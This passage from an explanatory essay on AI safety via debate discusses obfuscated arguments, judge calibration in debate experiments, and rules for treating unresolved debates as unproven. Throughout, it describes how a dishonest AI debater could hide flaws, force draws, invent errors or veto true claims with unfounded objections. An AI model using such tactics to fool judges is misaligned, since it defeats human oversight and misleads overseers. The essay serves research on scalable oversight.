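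The opponent's effort and knowledge matter as much as the argument. Barnes told Filan that a transcript is evidence for the winning answer only if the other debater played reasonably and raised the relevant criticisms. In the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a reader asked what happens when one debater knows where the flaw is and the other does not. Irving replied that the debaters should be similar models and that the opponent should be able to examine the proposer's thoughts or context. Against a much stronger or very different model, Irving expects some arguments to have no available defense. A flaw that only one debater can locate is not obfuscated in the strict sense, but it still lowers f.

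A participant in the discussion of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggested giving one side more computing power and seeing whether the result changes. If an opponent with ten times the computing power finds a flaw that the first opponent missed, the first search was too weak. But if the result stays the same, the judge cannot conclude that the argument is sound. In the factoring example, finding a factor takes so much work that ten times the computing power would probably make no difference.

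### Debating whether an argument is obfuscated

The honest debater may know that an argument is suspicious but be unable to explain why in terms the judge can follow. Barnes gave Filan an example from mechanics, where an argument can look fishy to someone who knows that energy arguments are generally simpler. In quantum physics, Barnes said, "I have no idea what reasonable argument strategies are." The judge is in the same position in any field that only the debaters know.

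The same difficulty can affect the defense of an honest argument. To win, the honest debater has to persuade the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw if there had been one. Barnes and Christiano list three ways this can fail. The claim may be untrue, it may be true without the honest debater knowing it, or the honest debater may know it through an intuition built from many examples, which it cannot convey in a debate. In the last case, the debater has good evidence about f, but the judge's estimate does not change.

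A reader of the 2020 post proposed a second debate about whether the dishonest debater's argument is obfuscated. Barnes called this the obvious next step but worried that the reasons for suspicion may also be hard to justify in a debate. For example, an experienced physicist may feel that one approach will make a problem messy and another will keep it clean, but have no evidence for this beyond their experience of solving many problems. Barnes also noted that the argument only has to look unsuspicious to the judge, so it can still cause trouble if every expert finds it suspicious but none can explain why.

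The second debate helps when the reason for suspicion is much shorter than the argument, as it is for RSA-2048. In the physics debates, the reasons may be as long as the arguments. The dishonest debater can then obfuscate the second debate too, or accuse the honest argument of being obfuscated. If the judge cannot tell true accusations from false ones either, the likelihood ratio stays near 1.

Li and colleagues' rule against overly sensitive arguments is a form of this objection that a judge can check, because sensitivity can be calculated from the argument's structure. But an honest argument with many indispensable steps has the same structure. A judge can therefore use the objection to identify arguments that could contain a hidden flaw, but not to tell whether they do.

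In 2025, Barnes still hoped for a protocol that could distinguish debates in which the debaters would easily recognize which branch contained a flaw, if there were one, from debates in which they would not. Mathematicians have concepts that let them see quickly whether a proposed step in the primality proof is correct, but they have nothing comparable for picking the interval that contains a factor. A protocol that detected this difference would let the judge trust some long, fragile arguments for which f is nevertheless high, but nobody has found one. Barnes regards obfuscation as a completeness problem because a judge can stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but then cannot accept true claims that depend on such arguments.

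### Obfuscation and persuasion

When people first hear about debate, they often worry that a clever system will talk the judge into believing a falsehood. Irving and colleagues give an example in which a debater makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point. The opponent shows that the weaker point was misleading, but the judge is still tempted to believe the convincing one. In this example the opponent has found a flaw, and the judge gives the evidence the wrong weight. In an obfuscated debate the opponent has no flaw to point out, so even a judge who weighed the evidence perfectly couldn't decide who was right.

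Stalling lies between the two. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* considers plausible but misleading arguments that take a lot of counterargument to refute. The honest debater knows the refutation, but the judge runs out of patience before hearing all of it and goes with a first impression. A longer debate would solve this problem, but it would help against an obfuscated argument only if it were long enough to cover most of the tree.

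Monitors can catch some kinds of persuasion. Barnes suggested to Filan that monitors could watch for anything fishy, that the rules could ban harmful kinds of rhetoric, and that the debaters could argue over whether a claim used a dubious persuasive strategy. These measures all depend on the trick being visible in the words, but an obfuscated argument can consist entirely of calm, relevant statements, nearly all of them true.

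We can distinguish systematic bias from obfuscation by imagining a judge with unlimited time who reads every leaf. Irving made a similar distinction when Charlie Steiner, commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, asked about judges who systematically rate claims with negative sentiment as improbable. Irving divided the question of safety into whether people would reach acceptable answers if they examined every branch of the argument, and whether debate reaches the same answers while examining only a few. Systematic bias can lead the judge to a wrong answer even after a full examination, however long it lasts. With an obfuscated argument, a judge who is reliable on each leaf would eventually find the false one and reject the conclusion.

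## How confident judges are when they reach the wrong verdict

A judge who knows how hard it would be to find the flaw in an obfuscated argument should end the debate about as unsure as before. Experiments can test whether real judges do this only if they record judges' confidence as well as whether they were right. Most of the evidence so far comes from models that researchers instructed to debate but did not train to win.

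### Measuring confidence

Suppose two judges each decide 100 debates. Each gives 60 verdicts with 90 percent confidence and 40 with 65 percent, and each is right 80 times.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, of 60 verdicts at 90 percent | 54 | 42 |
| Right, of 40 verdicts at 65 percent | 26 | 38 |
| Accuracy | 80 percent | 80 percent |
| Average confidence | 80 percent | 80 percent |
| Wrong verdicts at 90 percent | 6 | 18 |
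| Brier score | 0.145 | 0.205 |
| AUROC | 0.69 | 0.31 |

Judges A and B have the same accuracy and the same average confidence, but B makes three times as many confident mistakes. The difference shows up when we compare confidence with accuracy at each confidence level. When the judges are 90 percent confident, A is right 90 percent of the time and B is right 70 percent of the time. When they are 65 percent confident, A is right 65 percent of the time and B is right 95 percent of the time.

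The Brier score condenses this into one number. It is the average squared difference between the judge's stated probability of being right and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. A wrong verdict scores 0.81 at 90 percent confidence and 0.42 at 65 percent. A judge who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. At 0.5, confidence does not indicate whether a verdict is right. Below 0.5, as for B, the judge tends to be more confident when wrong.

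Even without a debate, AI judges differ widely in how confident they are when they reach the wrong verdict. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares three of them on JudgeBench, a test in which a judge picks the better of two answers. JEV, an inexpensive judge, was at least 90 percent confident in 12 percent of its wrong verdicts, compared with 25 percent for GPT-6 and 68 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Debates in which the judge lacks the evidence

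Most early experiments hid a text from the judge. Michael and colleagues did this in debates about science fiction stories, and missed evidence led to many of the wrong verdicts. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters in a similar setting. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate, 78 percent after a single AI argued for one answer (consultancy), and 60 percent without help. AI judges were right 76, 54 and 48 percent of the time, respectively.

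*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding and logic, with weaker models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant had to argue for a randomly assigned answer. But when the judge could see all the material, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge to answer without a debate.

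In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael described an AI judge that believed a lone advocate about 90 percent of the time. Such a judge is nearly always wrong when the advocate argues for the wrong side.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, measured the confidence of people judging disputed factual claims about topics such as COVID-19. Debate improved the judges' Brier score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335 and left judges markedly overconfident at the upper end of the scale. Saying 50 percent every time would score 0.25, so the judges did worse than that before the debate and only slightly better afterwards.

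### People become surer with or without an opponent

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recorded beliefs and confidence before and after a debate. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, covering ten developments in science and technology that few people know well. One true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. Its false counterpart is that the government only funded exploratory research and then concluded that such flights were not viable.

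Each judge first answered a general question, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist, then chose one of the two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns per side and at most 100 words per turn, before choosing and rating again. The researchers balanced the sample so that about half the judges began with the wrong general belief.

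Among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41 to 58 percent and average confidence from 58 to 68. About 21 percent of them switched from the false statement to the true one, and 4 percent switched the other way. In the consultancy condition, which had no opponent, the 80 people went from 51 to 49 percent accuracy, a change well within chance, while their confidence rose from 57 to 73.

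People who were more confident after reading a debate were also more often right. In a pooled sample, 61 percent of all verdicts were right, compared with 75 percent of those with a confidence of at least 85. These confident verdicts made up 27.6 percent of the total, and a quarter of them were wrong, so they accounted for about 18 percent of all wrong verdicts. The scale runs from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident", so a rating of 85 does not necessarily mean that the person saw an 85 percent chance of being right.

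Discussion among judges had a similar effect to consultancy. In one condition, small groups talked for three to ten minutes after reading the debate. Their accuracy barely changed, from 63 percent before the discussion to 62 percent after, but their confidence rose from 66 to 71.

Carro and colleagues do not sort individual mistakes by cause, but the setup suggests that missing evidence and prior belief were responsible. The arguments were short and the honest debater knew the relevant facts, but judges had agreed not to look anything up. In the supersonic debate, one side cites Concorde's commercial service and the other replies, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." An encyclopedia would settle this, but the judge has only the debaters' word.

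### AI judges are confident in whatever they started with

Most of the AI judges in the same study already knew the answers, so Carro and colleagues gave the models a right or wrong general belief in their instructions to get some judges who started out wrong. Without an assigned belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85 percent of the time before the debate and 79 percent after it, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent.

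| Judge | Starting belief | Percent right, before → after debate | Average confidence, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | right | 62 → 70 | 55 → 66 |
| People | wrong | 20 → 44 | 61 → 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | right | 91 → 93 | 87 → 82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | wrong | 13 → 8 | 83 → 80 |
| GPT-5.2 | wrong | 17 → 6 | 77 → 75 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | wrong | 6 → 8 | 96 → 87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | wrong | 4 → 20 | 94 → 88 |

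The averages include both right and wrong verdicts, but those for the AI judges with a wrong belief mostly reflect wrong ones. Even if Claude Sonnet 4 had given a confidence of 100 to every right verdict in its second row, its wrong verdicts there would have averaged at least 78. Debate made these judges slightly less confident, but they were still far too confident for judges who were wrong at least four times out of five.

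Their confidence also did not indicate when they were wrong. Among AI judges on panels, who rated the debate before talking to each other, the AUROC for predicting correctness from confidence was between 0.83 and 0.89 for those with a right starting belief and between 0.10 and 0.37 for those with a wrong one. Confidence rose by 10 points when an answer agreed with the judge's assigned belief and by 3.5 when it was correct. A supervisor who trusted only the most confident AI judges would do well when the judges' starting beliefs were right and worse than chance when they were wrong.

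Some of this may be role-play. The instructions told the models to answer from the assigned perspective, but also to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that stays wrong may be following the first instruction rather than misunderstanding the debate. The human judges actually held their beliefs, so the comparison between human and AI judges is uneven. AI models also aren't generally worse than people at stating probabilities. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a set of multiple-choice questions without a debate, two models had better Brier scores than the human tester.

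The smallest models made confident mistakes because the order of the arguments swayed them. Gemma-3-4B, with no assigned belief, was right 68 percent of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27 percent when it came second. Its confidence stayed above 93 in every condition. Both versions contained the same arguments, so missing evidence or a hard-to-find flaw can't explain the difference.

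### How a protocol changes a judge's readiness to agree

A protocol can make a judge more likely to accept any answer, whether or not it is correct. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) therefore counts errors on correct and incorrect answers separately. One model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second model, the critic, said whether it agreed with the solution, and a weaker judge labeled the solution correct or incorrect. The judge could see the whole problem and solution, and neither debater had to defend a position it did not hold. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

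Their error rates imply roughly these shares:

| Proposer and judge | What the judge saw | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | solution only | 40 percent | 35 percent |
| | solution and defense | 70 percent | 4 percent |
| | debate | 47 percent | 1 percent |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | solution only | 65 percent | 6 percent |
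| | solution and defense | 61 percent | 5 percent |
| | debate | 33 percent | 5 percent |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | solution only | 40 percent | 5 percent |
| | solution and defense | 42 percent | 7 percent |
| | debate | 42 percent | 5 percent |

On the puzzles, Opus 4.5 accepted 19 of the 47 wrong solutions, and 33 when it also read the proposer's defense. Yet its overall accuracy rose from 63 to 70 percent with the defense, because the judge nearly stopped rejecting correct solutions. Accuracy can therefore mislead in training, where each accepted wrong solution would reward the proposer for a mistake. The critic brought the number of accepted wrong solutions back down to 22.

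Elasky and colleagues' main measure was macro-F1, the average of one score for recognizing correct solutions and another for recognizing wrong ones. A judge that accepted everything Opus 4.6 proposed would be 61 percent accurate but have a macro-F1 of only 0.38. In the discussion of the team's forum write-up, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that F1 favors balanced guessing. If consultancy makes a judge say yes more often, debate could then look better than consultancy even if the judges in both were guessing.

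The authors replied with Youden's J, which is the share of correct solutions the judge accepts minus the share of wrong ones it accepts. J is zero for any judge who guesses, however often it says yes. For the larger Qwen pair on code, J comes to about 0.35 with consultancy and 0.62 with debate, so the critic helped the judge tell correct solutions from wrong ones. J hardly changed for gpt-oss.

The study does not report confidence systematically, but in one transcript the judge reached a wrong verdict with a confidence of 0.99. A gpt-oss proposer wrote a program that gives the wrong output when the input is zero, and the critic named this case. The judge replied with a table that wrongly showed the program handling zero separately, and accepted the solution. The refutation was short, and the judge could have confirmed it by tracing the three-line program.

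An AI reviewer's labels suggest that the weaker judges typically took shortcuts instead of checking solutions themselves. On code problems, when gpt-oss-20B and the smallest Qwen judge accepted a wrong solution, they took a shortcut 92 to 100 percent of the time, most often by repeating the proposer's claims as if that were a check. Even when gpt-oss-20B was right, it did its own checking in 67 to 82 percent of cases without a critic and only 16 to 31 percent with one. On the puzzles, judges usually adopted the proposer's rule and tested the solution against it. No human checked the reviewer's labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the judges could see all the evidence, and their errors look like deference to a debater.

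Judges can also defer to critics. In the forum write-up, the larger Qwen judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Critics probably err more often on hard questions, which would explain part of the drop.

A judge's verdict can also look wrong because the answer key is wrong. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results, with debate doing worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, judges accepted 90 percent of the solutions marked wrong after a debate, compared with 30 percent when they saw only the solution. The later paper traces this to faulty tasks and tests. It reports problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks, including a test that expected three files in one folder to have the same name. When a faulty test rejected a correct program,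 a judge who had confidently accepted that program was counted as confidently wrong.

### When the experts agree on a wrong answer

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used questions that were much harder for the judges. They were graduate-level and expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, answered only about 20 percent correctly on their own. In the debate condition, each strong model defended its first answer for five turns. In the alternative, called disagreement resolution, the two models looked for the specific point that caused their disagreement and could change their answers.

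Judges were right 49.2 percent of the time after debates, 62.1 percent after disagreement resolution, and 57 percent after reading separate arguments in which the two experts did not respond to each other. Always siding with the better expert would have given about 65 percent. Debate did worst on Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest set of questions, where accuracy ranged from 33 to 44 percent. Picking an expert at random would have given 50 percent, so the debates seem to have moved judges toward the wrong expert on these questions.

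The experts also rated their confidence as low, medium or high, which the researchers converted to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The experts were mostly about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Their Brier scores were about 0.10 when they kept or adopted the right answer and about 0.50 when they kept or adopted a wrong one, close to the 0.06 and 0.56 that an expert would score by always saying "high". Jiang and colleagues conclude that the experts were better calibrated on the right answers, but an expert with the same confidence in every answer could show a similar gap.

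When the experts agreed, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, adopted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. It nearly always did so even when both experts were wrong, a situation the paper calls an agreement trap. Carro and colleagues found that forced agreement also made AI panels less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, the share of correct group decisions fell from 49 to 44 percent.

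Jiang and colleagues do not report the judges' confidence or sort their errors by cause. The most likely cause is that the judges could not follow the subject and relied on how the experts argued. Missing evidence alone is unlikely to explain the errors, because on the hardest questions the judges reached better verdicts from the same experts' separate arguments than from a debate.

### None of these studies planted an obfuscated argument

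In the debates run by Carro and colleagues, the honest debater could locate the flaw because the false statements contradict published facts. In the debates run by Elasky and colleagues, one failing input or wrong grid cell refutes a wrong solution. Elasky and colleagues say that the obfuscated arguments problem does not directly apply to their protocol.

Some of their debates do involve flaws that both debaters missed. In the Opus debates, the critic endorsed a wrong solution on about 20 percent of the puzzles, and the judge usually followed the critic. But nobody in those debates objected to the solution, whereas the honest debater in an obfuscated debate says that something must be wrong without being able to locate the flaw. These results therefore cannot show whether such an objection would make the judge less confident.

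The expert questions used by Jiang and colleagues come closer, since some of the wrong answers may rest on steps that neither expert could settle, but nobody checked whether they did. The study also assumes that the experts don't argue dishonestly, so no debater in it is looking for an argument that is hard to refute.

Some experiments do include deliberate deception. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) instructed one debater to mislead the judge, for example by inventing a plausible error in a correct solution. That debater can identify the error it invented, and an able opponent can examine the disputed step. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) isolates persuasion by using one plan to fix the facts and conclusion of each turn and a separate plan to change only the style. This can show whether wording sways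 a judge, but not what happens when the honest side has no refutation.

Prompted models may not argue dishonestly well enough to produce obfuscation on their own. Researchers at New York University dropped a project on debates about code mainly for this kind of reason, according to *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*. Models such as Claude 3 Opus did not argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions. Although those models are from an older generation, their weakness means that the lack of obfuscated arguments in early experiments is weak evidence of how often a capable dishonest debater would use them.

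The good results for human judges may not carry over to obfuscated debates either. Debate probably corrected people's beliefs because the honest side could supply a fact, such as Concorde's years in service, that the other side could not explain away. When the dishonest argument is obfuscated, the honest side has no such reply. People might then notice that neither side had shown anything and stay near where they started, or they might become more confident anyway, as they did after consultancy and group discussion.

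An experiment could distinguish the two. Experimenters would need sound and flawed arguments of the same length and style, and could use Barnes and Christiano's recipe to produce the flawed ones. They would need to know what each flaw is and check that debaters working under realistic limits fail to find it. Judges would state the probability that an argument is sound before and after each debate. If half of the arguments are flawed and the debaters cannot tell which, a well-calibrated judge should stay close to 50 percent for every argument.

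## Treating an unresolved debate as unproven

If a debate leaves the judge no surer of a claim than before, the claim counts as unproven under the default-to-unclear rule, and nobody acts as if it were true.

The early debates at OpenAI used the opposite default. Barnes and colleagues assumed that an argument was correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it, so obfuscated arguments could win. They also told judges to assume that no obvious objection remained if a debate ended with no objection in dispute. They were "pretty sure" that this assumption was wrong, because debaters choose their objections strategically. A debater with a 10 percent chance of winning gains from raising any objection with a better than 10 percent chance of success, whether or not it is true.

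### Why refusing both kinds of argument keeps soundness

The case for the rule rests on four premises:

1. The judge cannot tell an obfuscated argument for a false claim from a delicate honest argument, one for a true claim that a single mistake would overturn.
2. A judge who cannot tell the two apart will accept both about equally often.
3. Accepting a false claim does more harm than refusing a true one.
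4. The judge notices when a debate has settled nothing.

If all four hold, the judge should reject both kinds of argument. This keeps soundness, because the judge accepts no obfuscated arguments, but gives up completeness, because the judge also rejects delicate honest ones.

Li and colleagues proved a lower bound on how many questions a judge must ask people to reject most flawed arguments while still accepting most sound ones. For an argument that needs all of its 1,024 leaves to be true, a judge who accepts flawed versions at most 1 percent of the time must ask at least 912 questions to accept the sound version 90 percent of the time.

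Obfuscation therefore need not make debate unsafe. Barnes confirmed this in 2025, in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post about the prover-estimator protocol, which builds the rule into its rewards. Barnes had written that the protocol should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Jacob Pfau of the UK AI Security Institute asked why, and wondered whether Barnes had already known that such arguments should threaten only completeness. Barnes replied, "I was always thinking this was a completeness problem."

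Nobody knows how many true claims this rule would leave unproven. There may be fewer than the number of fragile arguments suggests, because an honest debater needs only one robust argument for a claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect debaters who keep losing with fragile arguments to learn to use a robust one where it exists. Barnes thinks the honest side in the physics debates might have done better with more independent lines of evidence.

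Some questions may offer no independent evidence. Pfau suggests testing debaters on whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, when only the debaters can see the proof. A dishonest debater can present a different proof that is also correct, so the honest debater has to argue about which proof is more natural. It is unclear what would count as independent evidence that one proof is more natural than another.

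Judges can also apply the rule to single steps. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the judge's instructions for mathematics problems put the burden of proof on the debater who offers the solution. That debater may use facts from a typical undergraduate degree without proof, but the judge must mark the solution incorrect if the debater cites an advanced result without proving it. This stops debaters from winning with invented theorems, but it also makes a correct answer lose if it relies on a real advanced theorem that the debater did not prove. The judge has to pick a winner for training, but outside training people should keep "unproven" separate from "false", because refusing to accept a claim gives no reason to believe its opposite.

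### What an acceptance threshold guarantees

A judge who states probabilities can choose to accept only claims whose probability after the debate is at least some threshold t. If the judge is calibrated, at most a fraction 1 − t of the accepted claims are false, whatever the debaters do. With t = 0.9, for example, the accepted claims have an average probability of at least 90 percent. Calibration means that this average matches the share that are true, so at most 10 percent are false.

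Treating an unresolved debate as unproven limits the share of errors among accepted claims. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how many false claims a persuader can get accepted in total when the persuader controls all the evidence. Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge knows that 30 percent of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least 50 percent likely. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but must report the full result.

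An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to convictions in 30 percent of cases. The prosecutor gets more convictions with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, concludes that each incriminated defendant is 50 percent likely to be guilty, and convicts all 60.

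The same reasoning applies to claims in a debate. Let π be the judge prior, the probability of a claim before the debate, and suppose it is below t. A calibrated judge's probabilities after the debates must average π, because evidence that raises the probability in some cases has to lower it in others. If the judge accepts a share A of all claims, each with a probability of at least t, then A × t cannot exceed π, so A is at most π/t. At most 1 − t of these are false, so the false claims that the judge accepts make up at most

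π(1 − t)/t

of all claims. For π = 0.3, the worst cases are:

| Threshold t | Accepted, of 100 claims | False claims among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 33.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.99 | 30.3 | 0.3 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the number of false acceptances to a ninth. Every true claim in this table is still accepted, because the persuader can produce evidence that brings it up to the threshold.

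Real debaters often can't find the flaw in a dishonest argument. Suppose the judge's only evidence is that the opponent found no flaw. A judge who starts at even odds can become 90 percent confident that the argument is sound only if the opponent would find an existing flaw at least 89 percent of the time. If the judge starts at 30 percent, the opponent must find it at least 95 percent of the time. Opponents find flaws in delicate arguments far less often than this, so the judge does not accept any of these arguments, even the honest ones.

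A stricter judge can still be persuaded. Robertson found that the prosecutor still benefits when the judge cares far more about avoiding wrongful convictions than about reaching just verdicts, provided the prosecutor does not underestimate how much more. For example, evidence designed to make the judge exactly 90 percent sure will not secure a conviction if the judge requires 95 percent.

An opponent with separate evidence would usually make persuasion harder, but not always. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, showed that a second source of evidence can leave the decision-maker worse off when disclosing evidence is burdensome, because each side may disclose less if it expects the other to disclose more. The bound on false acceptances holds even then, since it requires only that the judge be calibrated.

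### What happens when the judge is miscalibrated

The judge described earlier overestimated how often opponents find flaws and was 91 percent confident in each of 1,999 unrefuted arguments, 999 of which were flawed. With a threshold of 0.9, this judge accepts all of them, so about 50 percent of the accepted arguments are flawed, although the bound allows at most 10 percent. A threshold of 0.95 would reject all 1,999 arguments, including the 1,000 sound ones.

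Raising the threshold can even increase the share of errors if the judge tends to be more confident when it is wrong than when it is right. Many of the AI judges showed this tendency when Carro and colleagues gave them a wrong starting belief.

A judge can be well calibrated overall and still make most of its errors on obfuscated arguments. Suppose a judge accepts 1,000 claims at 90 percent confidence. Of the 900 that rest on ordinary arguments, 9 are false, and of the 100 that rest on obfuscated arguments, 90 are false. In total 99 claims are false, so the judge is almost perfectly calibrated and the bound holds. A dishonest debater could save its obfuscated arguments for the questions where a mistake does the most damage.

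### Which claim needs the proof

Suppose a company uses debates to check 1,000 plans, of which 50 are dangerous, and none of the debates settles whether a plan is dangerous. If the company carries out only plans that have been proved safe, it carries out none, so it avoids the 50 dangerous plans but gives up 950 harmless ones. If it stops only plans that have been proved dangerous, it carries out all 1,000. Both policies treat unresolved claims as unproven, but only the first protects the company from the dangerous plans.

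An acceptance threshold alone would not protect it either. A judge who knows that 95 percent of the plans are safe starts out 95 percent sure of each one. The judge learns nothing from the debate and stays above a threshold of 0.9, so the judge accepts all 1,000 plans, and the 5 percent that are dangerous are within the bound. The default-to-unclear rule is stricter because it requires the debate itself to prove the claim, however plausible the claim was beforehand.

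The choice of which claim must be proved also determines whether an obfuscated argument helps a dishonest debater. If opponents must prove that a plan is dangerous, its defender can win by using such an argument to keep the debate unresolved. This doesn't work if the defender must prove that the plan is safe. The burden of proof should therefore fall on the debater whose claim would allow the more harmful action.

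This rule will stop many harmless plans, because claims of safety tend to need delicate arguments. A proof of safety has to cover every step of a plan, while one harmful step is enough to show that the plan is dangerous.

### When waiting also does harm

Refusing to decide is a familiar option in statistics, called the reject option. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, worked out when a pattern classifier should use it. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a mistake, 0 for a correct answer, and d for withholding an answer. If the most likely answer has probability p, the average penalty for giving it is 1 − p. The classifier should therefore answer only if p is at least 1 − d.

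With d = 0.1, the system should answer only when an answer is at least 90 percent likely to be correct. With d = 0.5 and two possible answers, it should always answer, since one of them is at least 50 percent likely to be correct. A threshold of 0.9 therefore makes sense only if a mistake is about ten times as bad as giving no answer.

A company might have a security hole that attackers are already using and a patch written by an AI system. After a debate, the judge is 80 percent sure that the patch is sound. Installing a bad patch would cost 100, and leaving the hole open costs 30. The expected cost of installing the patch is 20, so the company should install it. With these costs the threshold should be 70 percent, and a judge who insists on 90 percent makes the company worse off. When every option can do harm, somebody has to compare the consequences, because calling the patch "unproven"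 doesn't settle which option is better.

The rule works best when the user loses little by rejecting an output. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI system that does research in a sealed data center for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends out a paper. The company debates the paper n times and uses it only if it passes every time. If the paper fails any of the debates, the company loses work that would have taken people one or two weeks.

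Repeating the debate filters out mistakes that vary from one debate to the next. If a false paper has a 30 percent chance of passing a debate, it has a 0.24 percent chance of passing five independent ones. A true paper with a 95 percent chance of passing each debate has a 77 percent chance of passing all five. Repetition does little against an obfuscated flaw. If each debate has a 0.1 percent chance of finding the flaw, and the judge accepts whatever nobody refutes, the paper has a 99.5 percent chance of passing all five. The judge therefore has to apply the default-to-unclear rule within each debate as well.

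### A critic who alleges a flaw it cannot find

Treating claims as unproven when their debates are unresolved gives dishonest critics an easy way to block true claims. A critic can leave the debate over every delicate honest argument unresolved by alleging that the argument contains a hidden mistake. Training that rewards critics when claims are refused gives them a reason to learn this tactic.

Penalizing critics whose complaints turn up no flaw would deter unfounded complaints, but it would also discourage honest critics, who usually can't find the flaw in an obfuscated argument either. Barnes and Christiano used a similar penalty for a different problem. Dishonest debaters could prolong a debate by repeating the same question, so the rules made debaters give up a small part of their score each time they chose which branch to pursue.

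A better remedy is to allow only objections that somebody can check. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, for example, a calculation exposes a false sensitivity objection. An honest proposer with a robust argument therefore wins every debate, and dishonest critics can no longer veto the claim. However, true claims that have only delicate arguments still fail.

### What a draw should pay

Training also requires a score for each debate, and a natural choice is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 to each side for a draw. Suppose a dishonest debater would win only 10 percent of debates that reach a verdict. It would average 0.1 points by arguing normally and 0.5 by making the argument too confusing to settle. Barnes and colleagues list forcing a draw as a possible dishonest strategy, and Buhl and colleagues describe obfuscated arguments as a way to do it.

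People could still refuse to act on unresolved claims, so the half point would not directly lead them to accept false ones. But it would train debaters to obfuscate whenever they expect to lose.

Changing how the debaters share the point does not solve the problem. Here is who gains from forcing a draw if a dishonest debater on either side would otherwise win 10 percent of the time:

| Draw pays the proposer | Draw pays the critic | Who gains by forcing one |
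|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | a dishonest critic |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | a dishonest debater on either side |
| 1 | 0 | a dishonest proposer |

The top row matches the default-to-unclear rule, and the bottom row matches OpenAI's earlier default. Since the two rewards add up to 1, at least one is always above 0.1. The top row is safest for people who use the answers, because a dishonest critic can only cause false rejections.

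If both debaters got zero reward for a draw, a debater with some chance of winning would no longer gain by forcing one. But then an honest debater would lose its reward whenever its opponent obfuscated, and the game would no longer be zero-sum. The debaters would share an interest in reaching a verdict, perhaps by agreeing on an answer the judge will accept, and debate relies on them having no such shared interest.

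### Adjusting caution after mistakes

An acceptance threshold is only as reliable as the judge's probabilities. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) introduces a method that does not need accurate probabilities, because it becomes more cautious after each observed mistake. It is a conformal method, which means it adjusts a system's decisions to keep the error rate near a chosen target.

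An AI agent considers several actions, including a cautious baseline such as doing nothing. Weaker overseers score every action. The penalty Δ for an action is the total difference between its scores and the baseline's. The system then picks the action with the highest value of U − λΔ, where U measures how much the agent favors the action and λ is the level of caution. Afterwards it observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and changes λ:

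λ ← λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here α is the target for the average loss and η sets the size of the adjustments. With a target of 5 percent, a full loss raises λ by 0.95η, and an action without loss lowers it by 0.05η. These changes cancel out when one action in twenty causes a full loss and the rest cause none.

After n actions, the average loss is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n

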